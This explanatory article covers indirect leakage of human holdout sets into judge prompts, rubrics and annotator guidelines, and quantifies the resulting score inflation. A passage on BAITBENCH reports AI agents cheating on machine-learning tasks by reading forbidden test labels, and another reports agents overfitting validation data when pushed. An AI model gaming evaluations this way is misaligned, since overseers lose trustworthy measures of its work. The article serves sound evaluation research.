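# Indirect leakage of human holdout sets into rubrics, prompts and annotator guidelines

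## What a human holdout set is for and how information escapes from it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then collect people's judgments of its answers and adjust the model towards the answers that people liked, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training produces far more answers than anyone could read, so a program does most of the scoring. The developers check whether the program's scores still match human opinion by using a human holdout set, a collection of human judgments that they keep out of training and reserve for this check.

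The judgments usually come as preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person thought was better. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the field uses this format because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, so both responses may be wrong. Labellers also follow written annotator guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The meaning of "better" therefore depends partly on instructions that people can revise.

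### The scoring program

Two kinds of program score responses. The first is a reward model, a language model that developers have retrained on preference pairs to output a single number for a response. In the standard version, if responses A and B score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model's probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make these probabilities fit the human labels as closely as possible.

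A judge is a language model that receives its instructions in words, so it needs no training of this kind. The judge prompt is the full text it receives. Lambert reproduces a well-known one from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. Its instructions are to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the length and order of the two responses, and to finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A judge prompt may also contain few-shot examples, which are labelled pairs that show the judge how to decide.

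It often also contains a rubric, an explicit list of criteria. One of Lambert's examples is for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria range from a hard rule that the response names exactly five artefacts to a looser principle that the language should stimulate curiosity. Developers can use such a rubric as the reward, with a judge marking each response against the criteria.

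Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judge's label costs under a cent. Human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas a judge's labels are consistent but can have the same bias in every comparison. More labels from the same judge will not expose that bias, so developers still want some human labels to check against.

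The usual measure for that check is agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that humans preferred.

### One round of training

With a judge as the scorer, a round of training goes like this:

1. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The judge scores the responses.
3. A training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
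4. The developers run the judge on the human holdout set and compute its agreement. If the figure is good enough they start another round, and if it is not they repair the judge.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the same loop with a reward model instead of a judge. Each round consists of collecting preferences, training the reward model on them and optimising the policy against it.

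Step 3 searches for whatever scores well, including responses that score well only because the judge scores them wrongly. In the judge version of the loop, new evidence about human opinion enters at step 4. If the number from step 4 is too high, the developers keep training against a faulty judge, believing that people agree with it.

### Why the check works, when it works

Write $J$ for the judge with its prompt fixed, and let the holdout set contain $n$ pairs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with human labels $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The measured agreement is

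$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[J(x_i) = h_i].$$

Suppose the pairs are a random sample of the comparisons that matter, and the developers settled on $J$ without any knowledge of the pairs. Then each term equals 1 with probability $p$, the judge's true agreement, and the average is centred on $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 200 pairs and a true agreement of 75%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a single check will land between 69% and 81% about 95 times in 100. That range is wide, but the error is as likely to overstate the judge's agreement as to understate it.

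The estimate depends on the judge being independent of the pairs. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that the holdout method is valid because the predictor is independent of the holdout data, but that in practice people rarely use a holdout set only once. They describe an analysis as a chain of steps, each of which uses the same data and the results of earlier steps. Every step might be sound on new data, but once an earlier result determines the next step, what is being tested depends on the data used to test it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Their examples of this adaptive reuse include tuning a model's settings, deciding when to stop training, and "analyst-in-the-loop decisions", which is a fair description of an engineer reading the judge's mistakes and rewriting its prompt.

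So the condition is stricter than not training on the held-out pairs. It also requires that nobody used them to choose the judge prompt, rubric, few-shot examples, annotator guidelines or underlying model. Breaking this condition need not make the judge worse, since an engineer may learn something true from a held-out pair and improve the judge for every future comparison. But the developers can no longer measure that improvement on the pairs that suggested it.

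An old remedy in machine learning is to keep two sets. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) distinguishes validation data, which developers use to make decisions during development, from test data, which they should use once at the end. It calls repeated evaluation on one set "multi-test leakage", because somebody has very probably used the results to make decisions. For judges, the validation data are a development set of labelled pairs that the team may read and tune on freely. At the other extreme, a fresh sample consists of newly labelled pairs that nobody who shaped the pipeline has seen. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) kept 108 human-rated items apart from the 540 on which they tuned a judge prompt. Chance-corrected agreement for the judge model used in tuning fell from 0.555 to 0.350.

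It is easy to confuse a development set with a holdout set. Lambert suggests, in an exercise in his book, a held-out evaluation of 50 to 200 examples for a reward model, small enough to use while tuning. This is good advice for building a development set, but a team that uses the set for tuning and still calls it "held out" no longer has an independent check.

### Direct and indirect leakage

Direct leakage happens when held-out examples enter the data that developers deliberately train a model on. For example, someone might merge two files and train the reward model on the pairs meant to test it. Indirect leakage is any other way that information from the held-out examples reaches the pipeline, such as through a prompt, a rubric, a guideline or a later public release. It includes cases where a web crawler collects a held-out pair that ends up in pretraining text, because nobody decided to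 train on that pair, even though it reaches the model's weights.

Researchers also use "indirect" in other ways. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, use "indirect data leaking" only for cases where people type test items into commercial models that the vendor later updates on user data. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, use the word for synthetic training data (examples written by another model) that resembles the test. When they added one popular synthetic dataset to a model's training, its score on the public coding test HumanEval rose by 9%, but its score on a new test of their own did not change. They list overfitting during model selection as a separate problem, although it is among the most common forms of indirect leakage for a human holdout set.

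It is more useful to sort leaks by where the information enters. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, distinguishes three entry points.

Information can escape through the rows of a dataset when examples with a common source end up on both sides of the split. This happens easily with preference data, where one prompt can produce many pairs. Lambert recounts that for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. If a team splits its data at random by pair instead of by prompt, most held-out pairs will share a prompt with pairs in the training set.

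Information can leak **through the features** when a test example has a near-duplicate in the training data, such as the same question in other words. A search for matching strings will not find this kind of duplicate.

Information can escape through the evaluator when someone repeatedly queries the same holdout set and uses the results to guide their changes, even if no data passes between the datasets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a puzzle-solving contest for AI systems. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants had overfitted to tasks they had never seen.

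Prasad and colleagues built a task around each entrance, and the one for the evaluator is the most instructive here. Its labels are fair coin flips, so no rule can be expected to predict them with better than 50% accuracy. An agent can beat that on the public test only by fitting those particular labels, and the gain cannot carry over to a hidden set with new coin flips. The graders marked 16.3% of runs on this task as cheating, against 82.5% on the task with shared sources. The 16.3% figure understates how much the agents used the test labels. Agents frequently read them and scored candidate solutions with them, which the instructions forbade. The graders were told not to count this as cheating in itself, so long as the submitted solution did not have the leak built into it and scored close to chance on the hidden data. The tasks use synthetic tables of numbers, so the rates are little evidence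 about judge prompts, but the three entrances apply there reasonably well.

The evaluator usually reveals much more about a human holdout set than a score. An agreement score on 200 pairs can take only 201 values, so it carries less than eight bits of information. A list of the pairs the judge got wrong reveals all 200 labels, because the team knows what the judge picked and can flip its choices on those pairs. The list also lets people read the prompts and responses and form theories about them.

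### One held-out pair, followed outwards

Suppose a team has 200 held-out pairs and a judge whose true agreement with human labels is 75%. On a typical run, the judge differs from the human labels on about 50 pairs. The team reads those failures, rewrites the judge prompt and runs the check again, repeating this until it has tried 50 versions, then keeps the best one. In the simplest case, none of the rewording changes the true agreement. The best version will still almost certainly score above 75% on the held-out pairs, by a margin that depends on the size of the set and how the team used it.

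In one of the failures, a tenant wants a message to a landlord about a broken boiler. Response A is a formal five-paragraph letter that cites housing law. Response B is four sentences long and asks for a repair by Friday. The human label is B, but the judge picked A.

This pair can leak most quickly through the judge prompt. An engineer might add a line telling the judge to prefer messages that the user could send without editing. Or the engineer might paste in the whole pair, label included, as a few-shot example, so that on the next run the judge's instructions already contain the answer to one of the test questions. This second kind of mistake can happen even when a project takes deliberate precautions. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) reports an audit of a project that used language models to measure shared decision-making in children's medical visits. The code that picked few-shot examples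 excluded the recording under test but could still include another recording of the same patient, and did so for 3 of 21 recordings. Labelled examples from held-out patients had also got into stored predictions that were later used to train a second model. The audit did not quantify the damage, because the faults interacted.

The boiler pair can also become the rubric criterion "States a date by which the user wants a reply." A person may write the criterion, or a language model may write it after being shown the failures and asked for a better rubric. If the rubric is then used as a reward, the policy trains on it across thousands of prompts, and the pair influences the policy's weights even though no training file contains it.

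Or the team decides that the judge was partly right and that the labellers need clearer instructions. It adds a clause to the annotator guidelines saying that brevity matters more than legal detail in everyday correspondence. Such revisions are a normal part of buying data. Lambert describes contracts that deliver preference data in weekly batches, with the first weeks used for calibration. Labellers apply the new clause to the next batch, a reward model trains on that batch, and the team tests the reward model on the holdout set that prompted the clause. If the team also relabels the old pairs under the new guidelines, the holdout labels shift along with the reward model they are used to test.

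Finally, the team may publish its 200 pairs with a paper so that others can repeat the work. Other people copy the file, a crawler collects the copies, and a year later the pairs are in the pretraining text of the model that the team picks as its next judge. Lambert names web scraping as the most common cause of contamination. The standard defence is to search the training data for sequences of words that also occur in the test. One project he cites used eight-word sequences. This kind of search can find a verbatim copy of the boiler pair in a pretraining corpus, but it will not find the pair in the rubric or the guidelines, because they contain none of its original phrases.

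## How much a short text can overfit a holdout set

Even one line added to a judge prompt can spoil a measurement on 200 pairs. We can calculate the inflation, meaning a judge's measured agreement on the holdout set minus its true agreement, with fairly simple statistics. We will use the example of the team with 200 pairs, a judge at 75% and 50 versions of its prompt.

### Luck in one check and in the best of fifty

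A single check of one judge has no inflation on average, only sampling noise with a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

Suppose instead that the team scores 50 versions, that all of them have a true agreement of 75%, and that their errors are unrelated. Each score is then 75% plus its own draw of noise, and the team keeps the version with the largest draw. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write $\kappa_K$ for the expected largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The expected inflation of the winner is therefore

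$$\kappa_{50} \times 3.1 \approx 7 \text{ points},$$

and a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time reads as 82%. Every one of the 50 scores was an honest measurement. The bias comes from keeping the highest, and statisticians call it the winner's curse.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the winning score shows which candidate happened to do best on these particular items, whereas developers usually want to know how well that candidate will do on fresh ones. The score matches performance on fresh items when nobody searched among candidates, and the gap between them grows as the search goes on.

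The figure of 7 points rests on two assumptions that don't hold for real prompts. One is that the versions make unrelated errors. In practice they share most of their wording and run on the same model, so they tend to get the same pairs right. Two unrelated judges at 75% accuracy would disagree on 37.5% of pairs. If the team's versions disagree with one another on only 10% of pairs, most of the noise raises or lowers all their scores together and doesn't affect which one wins. Only the unshared noise contributes to the expected inflation, which is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{0.10/0.375}$ and falls to about 3.6 points. A 10% disagreement rate is realistic. In Hu and Tang's runs, where language models rewrote their own instructions, a rewrite changed whether the answer was right on roughly 3% to 20% of items.

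The other assumption is that all versions are equally good. If their true agreement varies, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true values have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the same as the noise, and the errors are again unrelated, the best of 50 will score about 9.7 points above the average version. Half of that lead reflects real quality, according to Hu and Tang's formula. Picking the best scorer is still a sensible way to choose a prompt here, even though the winner's score is about 5 points too high.

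Many teams try one rewrite at a time, rather than comparing 50 versions, and keep it if it beats the current prompt. This also produces a winner's curse. Suppose a rewrite is truly 2.2 points worse than the current prompt and changes the verdict on 10% of the pairs, so that the measured difference between the two prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points. The rewrite will still come out ahead about one time in six. When it does, it will look about 1.2 points better on average, so the team will record a small gain even though the prompt has become slightly worse.

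Hu and Tang compared their formula with real runs in which a model proposed four rewrites and kept the best if it beat the starting prompt. For rewrites accepted in the first round, scores on 16 items overstated the average gain by 9.1 points, where the formula predicted 9.0, and scores on 64 items overstated it by 3.2, where the formula predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points. The formula applies only to the first round. Later rounds reused the same items, and the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

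### A guarantee for versions fixed in advance

An expected inflation is an average, and a team may prefer a margin that it will rarely exceed. For one judge chosen without any knowledge of the pairs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an inflation of $\varepsilon$ or more at no higher than $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the team fixes $m$ judges in advance, the chance that at least one of them is inflated by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances, $m e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure probability $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

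$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/d)}{2n}}.$$

With $m = 50$, $d = 0.05$ and $n = 200$, this comes to about 13 points. So with 95% confidence, none of the 50 scores, including the winning one, is more than about 13 points too high.

The margin is wider than the 7 points of expected inflation partly because it has to hold in 95% of cases, and partly because the inequality allows for any true agreement rate and ignores similarity between the versions. Even for a single judge, the inequality gives a margin of 8.7 points, compared with 5 from the ordinary normal approximation.

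The margin grows very slowly with the number of versions, however. A list of 5,000 judges needs 17 points, only 4 more than a list of 50. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the equivalent result for sample size. When questions are fixed in advance, the sample needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If questions were always fixed in advance, reusing a holdout set would be little cause for concern.

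### When each result shapes the next version

The team in the example wrote its 50 prompts one at a time, scoring each before writing the next. If the early results had been different, it would have written different prompts, so the full set of candidates is much larger than 50 and includes prompts the team never wrote.

For this adaptive case, Dwork and colleagues show that if the analyst sees exact averages, the sample needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions. An artificial example with 200 held-out pairs shows why. Reversing any judge's verdict on one pair raises or lowers its score by half a percentage point, which reveals that pair's label. After 201 scores, one for the original judge and one for each reversal, someone would know all 200 labels and could build a "judge" that matched every label but did no better than before on new pairs.

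Nobody tunes a prompt like that, but a procedure that looks quite ordinary can also do damage. In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables, none of which had any relation to the labels. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the holdout data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. On the same holdout set the classifier scored over 63%. Its true accuracy was 50%. With 10,000 examples the standard error is half a point, so the result was about 26 standard errors away from the truth. (The same paper offers an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits the problem by giving less exact answers.)

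The paper also contains a way to bound the error in the adaptive case, by counting how much the analyst learned. Suppose that everything the team finds out from the holdout set before it settles on a final judge fits into $k$ bits. Then there are at most $2^k$ different things that it could have found out. For each of these, imagine the judge that the team would have gone on to build. This gives a list of at most $2^k$ judges, and since the list covers every possible outcome, it doesn't depend on which pairs the holdout set actually contains. The judge that the team really builds must be somewhere on the list. The union bound therefore applies with $m = 2^k$, and $k \ln 2$ takes the place of $\ln m$:

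$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

Ten pass/fail answers, such as "is agreement above 80%?", total 10 bits and give a margin of about 16 points on 200 pairs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applies the same counting argument to exact scores. Ten exact scores on 200 pairs, at nearly eight bits each, total about 77 bits and raise the margin to 37 points. A team that reads every item learns at least the 200 labels, and the margin reaches 60 points.

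| What the team learned before its final choice | Margin on 200 pairs | Margin on 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; one judge | 8.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Nothing; best of 50 judges fixed in advance | 13 points | 2.6 points |
| Ten pass/fail answers | 16 points | 3.2 points |
| Ten exact scores | 37 points | 9.4 points |
| Every label | 60 points | 59 points |

*One-sided margins at 95% confidence, from the formulas above.*

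The bottom row barely changes with the size of the set because a larger set also has more labels to learn. In every other row, the extra pairs help a great deal.

These margins are worst-case limits rather than forecasts. To inflate a score by anything near 37 points, a team would have to extract the labels about as efficiently as the verdict-reversing trick does, whereas engineers mostly use a score to decide whether to keep a change. Ten bits can identify one judge among 1,024. If those judges were all equally good and made unrelated errors, the best would score a little under 10 points too high on average, compared with the 16 that the formula allows. Still, if the judge measures 82% after ten exact scores, the guarantee allows a true agreement of 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin, so any confidence in the 82% has to come from knowing how the team worked.

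### Counting the text instead of the feedback

Once people have read the pairs, we can't usefully count what they learned, but the same argument works if we count what they could have written. What the engineer learned from the 200 pairs can affect the judge only through the prompt's text. If that text comes from a limited set of possibilities, fixed before anyone saw the pairs, then the number of possible judges is also limited.

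Suppose the team listed 1,000 candidate instructions beforehand and allowed itself to add one of them. Even if it studied the holdout set for a month before choosing, the choice would still carry about 10 bits of information, with a margin of 16 points.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has on the order of 100,000 of them. There are therefore roughly $100{,}000^{32}$ possible free-text instructions of 32 tokens. By the union bound, a guarantee that covers all of them has a margin of about 96 points on 200 pairs. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 74,000 pairs.

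This count treats gibberish and sensible instructions alike, although nobody would write the gibberish. A better method gives each possible text a weight before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and divides the tolerated failure probability among the texts in proportion to their weights. For a text with weight $P$, this replaces $\ln m$ with $\ln(1/P)$. A language model can supply the weights because it assigns a probability to any string, and it gives plain instructions much higher probabilities than strange ones.

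*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies a more refined version of this idea to prompts for detecting hate speech, tuned on only 150 to 300 examples. An automatic optimiser rewrote the prompt for 200 steps. Most runs minimised a guaranteed upper bound on the error rate, and one maximised accuracy alone. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the lowest bound, 46.8%, and an error rate of 11.2% on separate test data. The prompt tuned for accuracy was a long sentence about prejudice, group characteristics and intent. Its error rate was 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on the test data. Its bound was 163%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

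The confidence intervals of the test errors all overlap, so the result doesn't show that short prompts work better. It is more useful for showing how much looser the theory's ceilings on error are with small datasets. Earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues produced ceilings within a few points of the true error, using datasets of around 10,000 examples. With a few hundred examples, even a four-word question gets a ceiling about four times its actual error. For 200 pairs, the simple formula gives a margin of about 23 points for the four-word prompt and 46 for the long one, using the probabilities that Madras and colleagues report.

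The guarantee also requires the weights to be independent of the pairs, so it fails if the pretraining data of the language model that supplies the weights included the holdout set.

### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

Many public machine learning benchmarks have not become useless despite years of reuse, which suggests that the worst case is not typical. The best-known evidence comes from image classification. Researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both by repeating the original collection and labelling steps. Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

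Recht and colleagues argue that most of this drop is not overfitting. They divide it into an adaptivity gap (caused by tuning to the particular old images), a distribution gap (caused by any difference in the kind of image), and sampling error. Later models had more years of tuning behind them, so if adaptivity were the main cause, progress on the old images should have stopped carrying over to the new ones. Instead, each point of accuracy gained on the old set went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The new images seem to have been slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet set.

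The record of data-science competitions is more mixed. Kaggle, a competition site, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and bases the final ranking on another part, which it keeps private. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues in which the public scores predicted the private ranking remarkably well. But Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data leads to overfitting, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several competitions in which the public and private scores differed widely. Small samples seem especially vulnerable. *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a leaderboard that would stay accurate under repeated submissions, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a weakness in it that causes severe overfitting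 on small samples.

Mania and colleagues partly explain why some heavily reused test sets show little overfitting. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, where independent errors would give 62%. Testing thousands of similar models causes much less overfitting than testing thousands of different ones, for the same reason that similar prompts inflate scores less.

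The size of the test set matters at least as much. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even without allowing for similarity between models, a researcher could choose more than 257,000 models in advance, each with an accuracy of 75.6%, and have a 95% chance of measuring every model's accuracy to within one percentage point. With 200 pairs, the chance of measuring a single judge's accuracy that closely is only about one in three.

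### Research agents with a narrow view of the data

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a different explanation, that successful machine learning strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. If so, a researcher may see hundreds of scores and still end up with a model that depends very little on them. This is hard to test on human researchers, who can't forget what they have seen, so the experiment used AI agents, which can start afresh.

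An agent called the explorer, running on Claude Opus, spent up to several hundred iterations improving a model. It saw its scores on a validation set but never the examples. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent read its logs and condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, then built a model from that prompt and the training data, with no access to the validation set or the explorer's code. If this model matched the explorer's score, the short prompt must have contained everything useful the explorer had learned from the validation set.

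The eight tasks included image classification, language modelling and training a small reward model on Anthropic's public preference pairs. For 38 of the 41 new best scores, reproducers with 32-token prompts came within 5% of the explorer or beat it. All four reward model checkpoints met this standard. Reproducers given an empty prompt scored only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, which shows that the short prompts conveyed the strategy.

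In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far, which is one bit of feedback per attempt. It did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Limited feedback also allows a formal guarantee about overfitting. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, about 14 million possible sequences of answers end in a seventh improvement, so a sequence carries fewer than 24 bits of information. On the five classification tasks, scores on the validation set and a separate holdout set differed by 0 to 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins.

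Bertran and colleagues then set out to cause overfitting. They let explorers open the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels that an agent could memorise to raise its score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts could not match these gains at any of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but they fell short at only 6 of the other 64.

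The overfitting agents mostly trained on the validation examples, which is direct leakage. The stress tests therefore don't show what happens when an agent reads held-out examples and only writes instructions based on them. In these tests, though, agents that behaved well when they could see only scores stopped doing so once they had the examples and were pushed hard to raise the score.

### Which conditions hold for 200 preference pairs

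Some of this reassurance also applies to a small human holdout set. Successive judge prompts are usually similar, so their scores are correlated. Many useful instructions are also short and general, and a person could have thought of them without seeing the pairs.

The validation sets in the ordinary runs of *What Fits* were much larger than a holdout set of 200 pairs. They had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, except for the language-modelling task, which had 5 million tokens of text. For the one-bit feedback, the widest simple guarantee is 4.7 points on 5,000 examples and 23.5 points on 200 pairs.

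The argument that short descriptions limit overfitting is also weaker for a small holdout set. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16 to 17 bits, so 13 tokens could encode all the labels of 200 pairs, while 5,000 labels would need about 300 tokens. Ordinary instructions encode far less per token. But a prompt for reproducing a model is used by an agent that never sees the validation data, whereas a judge prompt is applied directly to the pairs that informed it. Anything in the judge prompt that is specific to those pairs can immediately raise the score.

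Preference labels are also easier to overfit than labels with more classes, because they have only two possible values. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting through repeated scoring gets harder as the number of classes grows. People also disagree about which response is better, so some of the judge's 50 apparent failures are questionable labels. A rule that "corrects" one of these raises measured agreement but may make the judge worse.

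Much of the evidence on ImageNet and Kaggle concerns rankings, so it is somewhat reassuring for a team that only wants to know which of two prompts is better. A team deciding whether a judge is good enough for another round of training also needs an accurate measure of agreement, because an inflated score can preserve the ranking and still put the judge above the threshold when its true agreement is below it.

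Teams most easily break the condition on feedback. The explorers in the ordinary runs saw scores, while an engineer repairing a judge reads the failures. Suppose the engineer finds a one-line rule that fixes five of the 50 failures and happens to spoil none of the 150 successes. Measured agreement rises by 2.5 points even if the rule doesn't help on other pairs. Ten such rules, each fixing a different five failures, would fit on half a page and take the judge from 75% to 100% on the holdout set. Most real rules will help somewhat on other pairs, so some of the gain would be real, but nobody could tell how much from the score on those 200 pairs.

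## Tuning judge prompts and choosing few-shot examples on held-out pairs

Ten rules that each fix five failures accumulate gradually, as a team repeats the loop from the earlier example. The team runs the judge, reads its disagreements with human labels, rewords the prompt or adds few-shot examples, reruns the judge on the same pairs and keeps the best version.

Programs can now run this loop without an engineer. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that re-tunes a judge while it is in use, because the conversations it scores change over time and its scores drift away from people's. In one version, a stronger model reads recent human scores and drafts twelve new rubrics, and the program then picks the best from among those twelve and the current rubric. Two other versions keep the instructions fixed and search for the set of worked examples that gives the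 best agreement with human scores.

In these experiments, the tuning program could use only conversations that the judge had already evaluated. Each new conversation therefore tests the current prompt before it can influence the next one. In a live service, this separation happens automatically because future conversations don't exist yet. A team with a fixed file of 200 pairs has to enforce it. If the team runs the tuning loop on its holdout set, information can enter the prompt in three ways. Someone can choose a prompt version based on its score, write a rule in response to a failure, or paste a held-out pair into the prompt as an example.

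### Choosing by score

Choosing by score leaves no trace in the text. The winning prompt may be one that somebody wrote before seeing any of the pairs.

This problem predates language-model judges. Around 2020, researchers were impressed by how well models could learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with about twelve candidate wordings for each. When they chose the wording using only the five examples in the prompt, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the best wording, which they identified using held-out examples. Choosing with five examples closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one.

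Some of those 5 to 7 points are probably luck, because the best wording seems to have been chosen on the same test examples used to report its accuracy. But some wordings are better than others, and finding them takes labels. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models could learn from a few examples. A judge prompt that contains no examples can mislead in the same way, because a team that picked it from 50 candidates using 200 human labels has still used those labels.

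A more recent experiment comes close to isolating the effect of choosing by score. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tuned the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. Language-model judges scored the reports from 0 to 1. The optimiser, GEPA, showed a strong model the agent's attempts on 24 training tasks and had it rewrite the prompts. GEPA then used 24 validation tasks to pick the best of seven candidates. The test set contained another 500 tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

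In the first run, the winning prompts raised the score by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on the test tasks, so the validation score alone would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. Answers copied from the training tasks can't explain this gap, since the validation tasks were about other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to choosing among candidates on a small sample with a noisy judge. The gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 over three runs, which is consistent with luck. Choosing among candidates this noisy should produce a gap of roughly 0.06, so luck could account for a good part of it. Tuning did help, with an average test gain of 0.107 over the three runs.

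### Writing a rule that a failure suggested

A rule written after reading a held-out pair carries more information about that pair than a choice between finished prompts does. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two example rules for an object-counting task. The broad rule is to list every item before giving the total, and the narrow one is to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits. When a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to errors, the prompt tends to grow longer and fill up with narrow rules.

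They express the problem as a quantity,

$$I(p) = |p| \times (1 - \bar{s}),$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the prompt in tokens and $\bar{s}$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A 400-token prompt whose rules apply to 70% of inputs on average would score 120, and a 1,000-token prompt whose rules apply to 20% would score 800. Nobody can measure $\bar{s}$ directly, so their method asks a language model to sort each proposed correction into general rules, patches for one case and matters of style, and discards the last two. With this and some related controls, accuracy on altered versions of the tasks rose by up to 11.8 points over a standard optimiser.

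In the example of the tenant's boiler, "prefer messages that the user could send without editing" is fairly broad, while "messages to landlords should name a day for the repair" is narrow. A reviewer could find and delete the narrow rule. It is harder to recognise a rule that sounds general but mostly fits the pairs it was drawn from.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. The prompts were for tasks such as legal classification, exam questions and mathematics, but the loop is nearly the same as for tuning a judge prompt. They gave GPT-5 every item in a working set, with the right answers. From the second round they also gave it the validation items that its last edit had fixed or broken, but they never gave it the test items.

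One of the tasks was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. GPT-5 replaced the single sentence in the original prompt's task section with a six-step procedure. The steps include checking whether the speaker made the statement out of court and whether the evidence would still matter if the statement were false. The procedure mentions no particular case and reads like general legal advice. With it, one of the smaller models went from 19 to 24 correct out of 25 validation items, but only from 35 to 36 out of 49 test items. On the test items, it corrected seven earlier errors and made six new ones.

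Across the 17 prompts that GPT-5 edited, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on test, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to the test set. The validation and test gains were 2.9 and 2.6 points for the exam questions, and 15.0 and 8.9 points for the other tasks. Twelve of the 17 edited prompts did better than the originals on validation, but three of those twelve did worse than the originals on test, by one item each.

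The validation items could influence these prompts through the prompts' scores on them and through GPT-5 reading them, and the individual results give a hint about which mattered more. In eight of the 17 runs, the program returned the last prompt regardless of its score. Those runs gained 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on test. The other nine, where the program chose the prompt by validation score, gained 8.0 and 6.7. So validation gains can apparently exceed test gains without any selection by score. This is weak evidence, though, because the two groups covered different tasks and models, and each validation set had at most 32 items.

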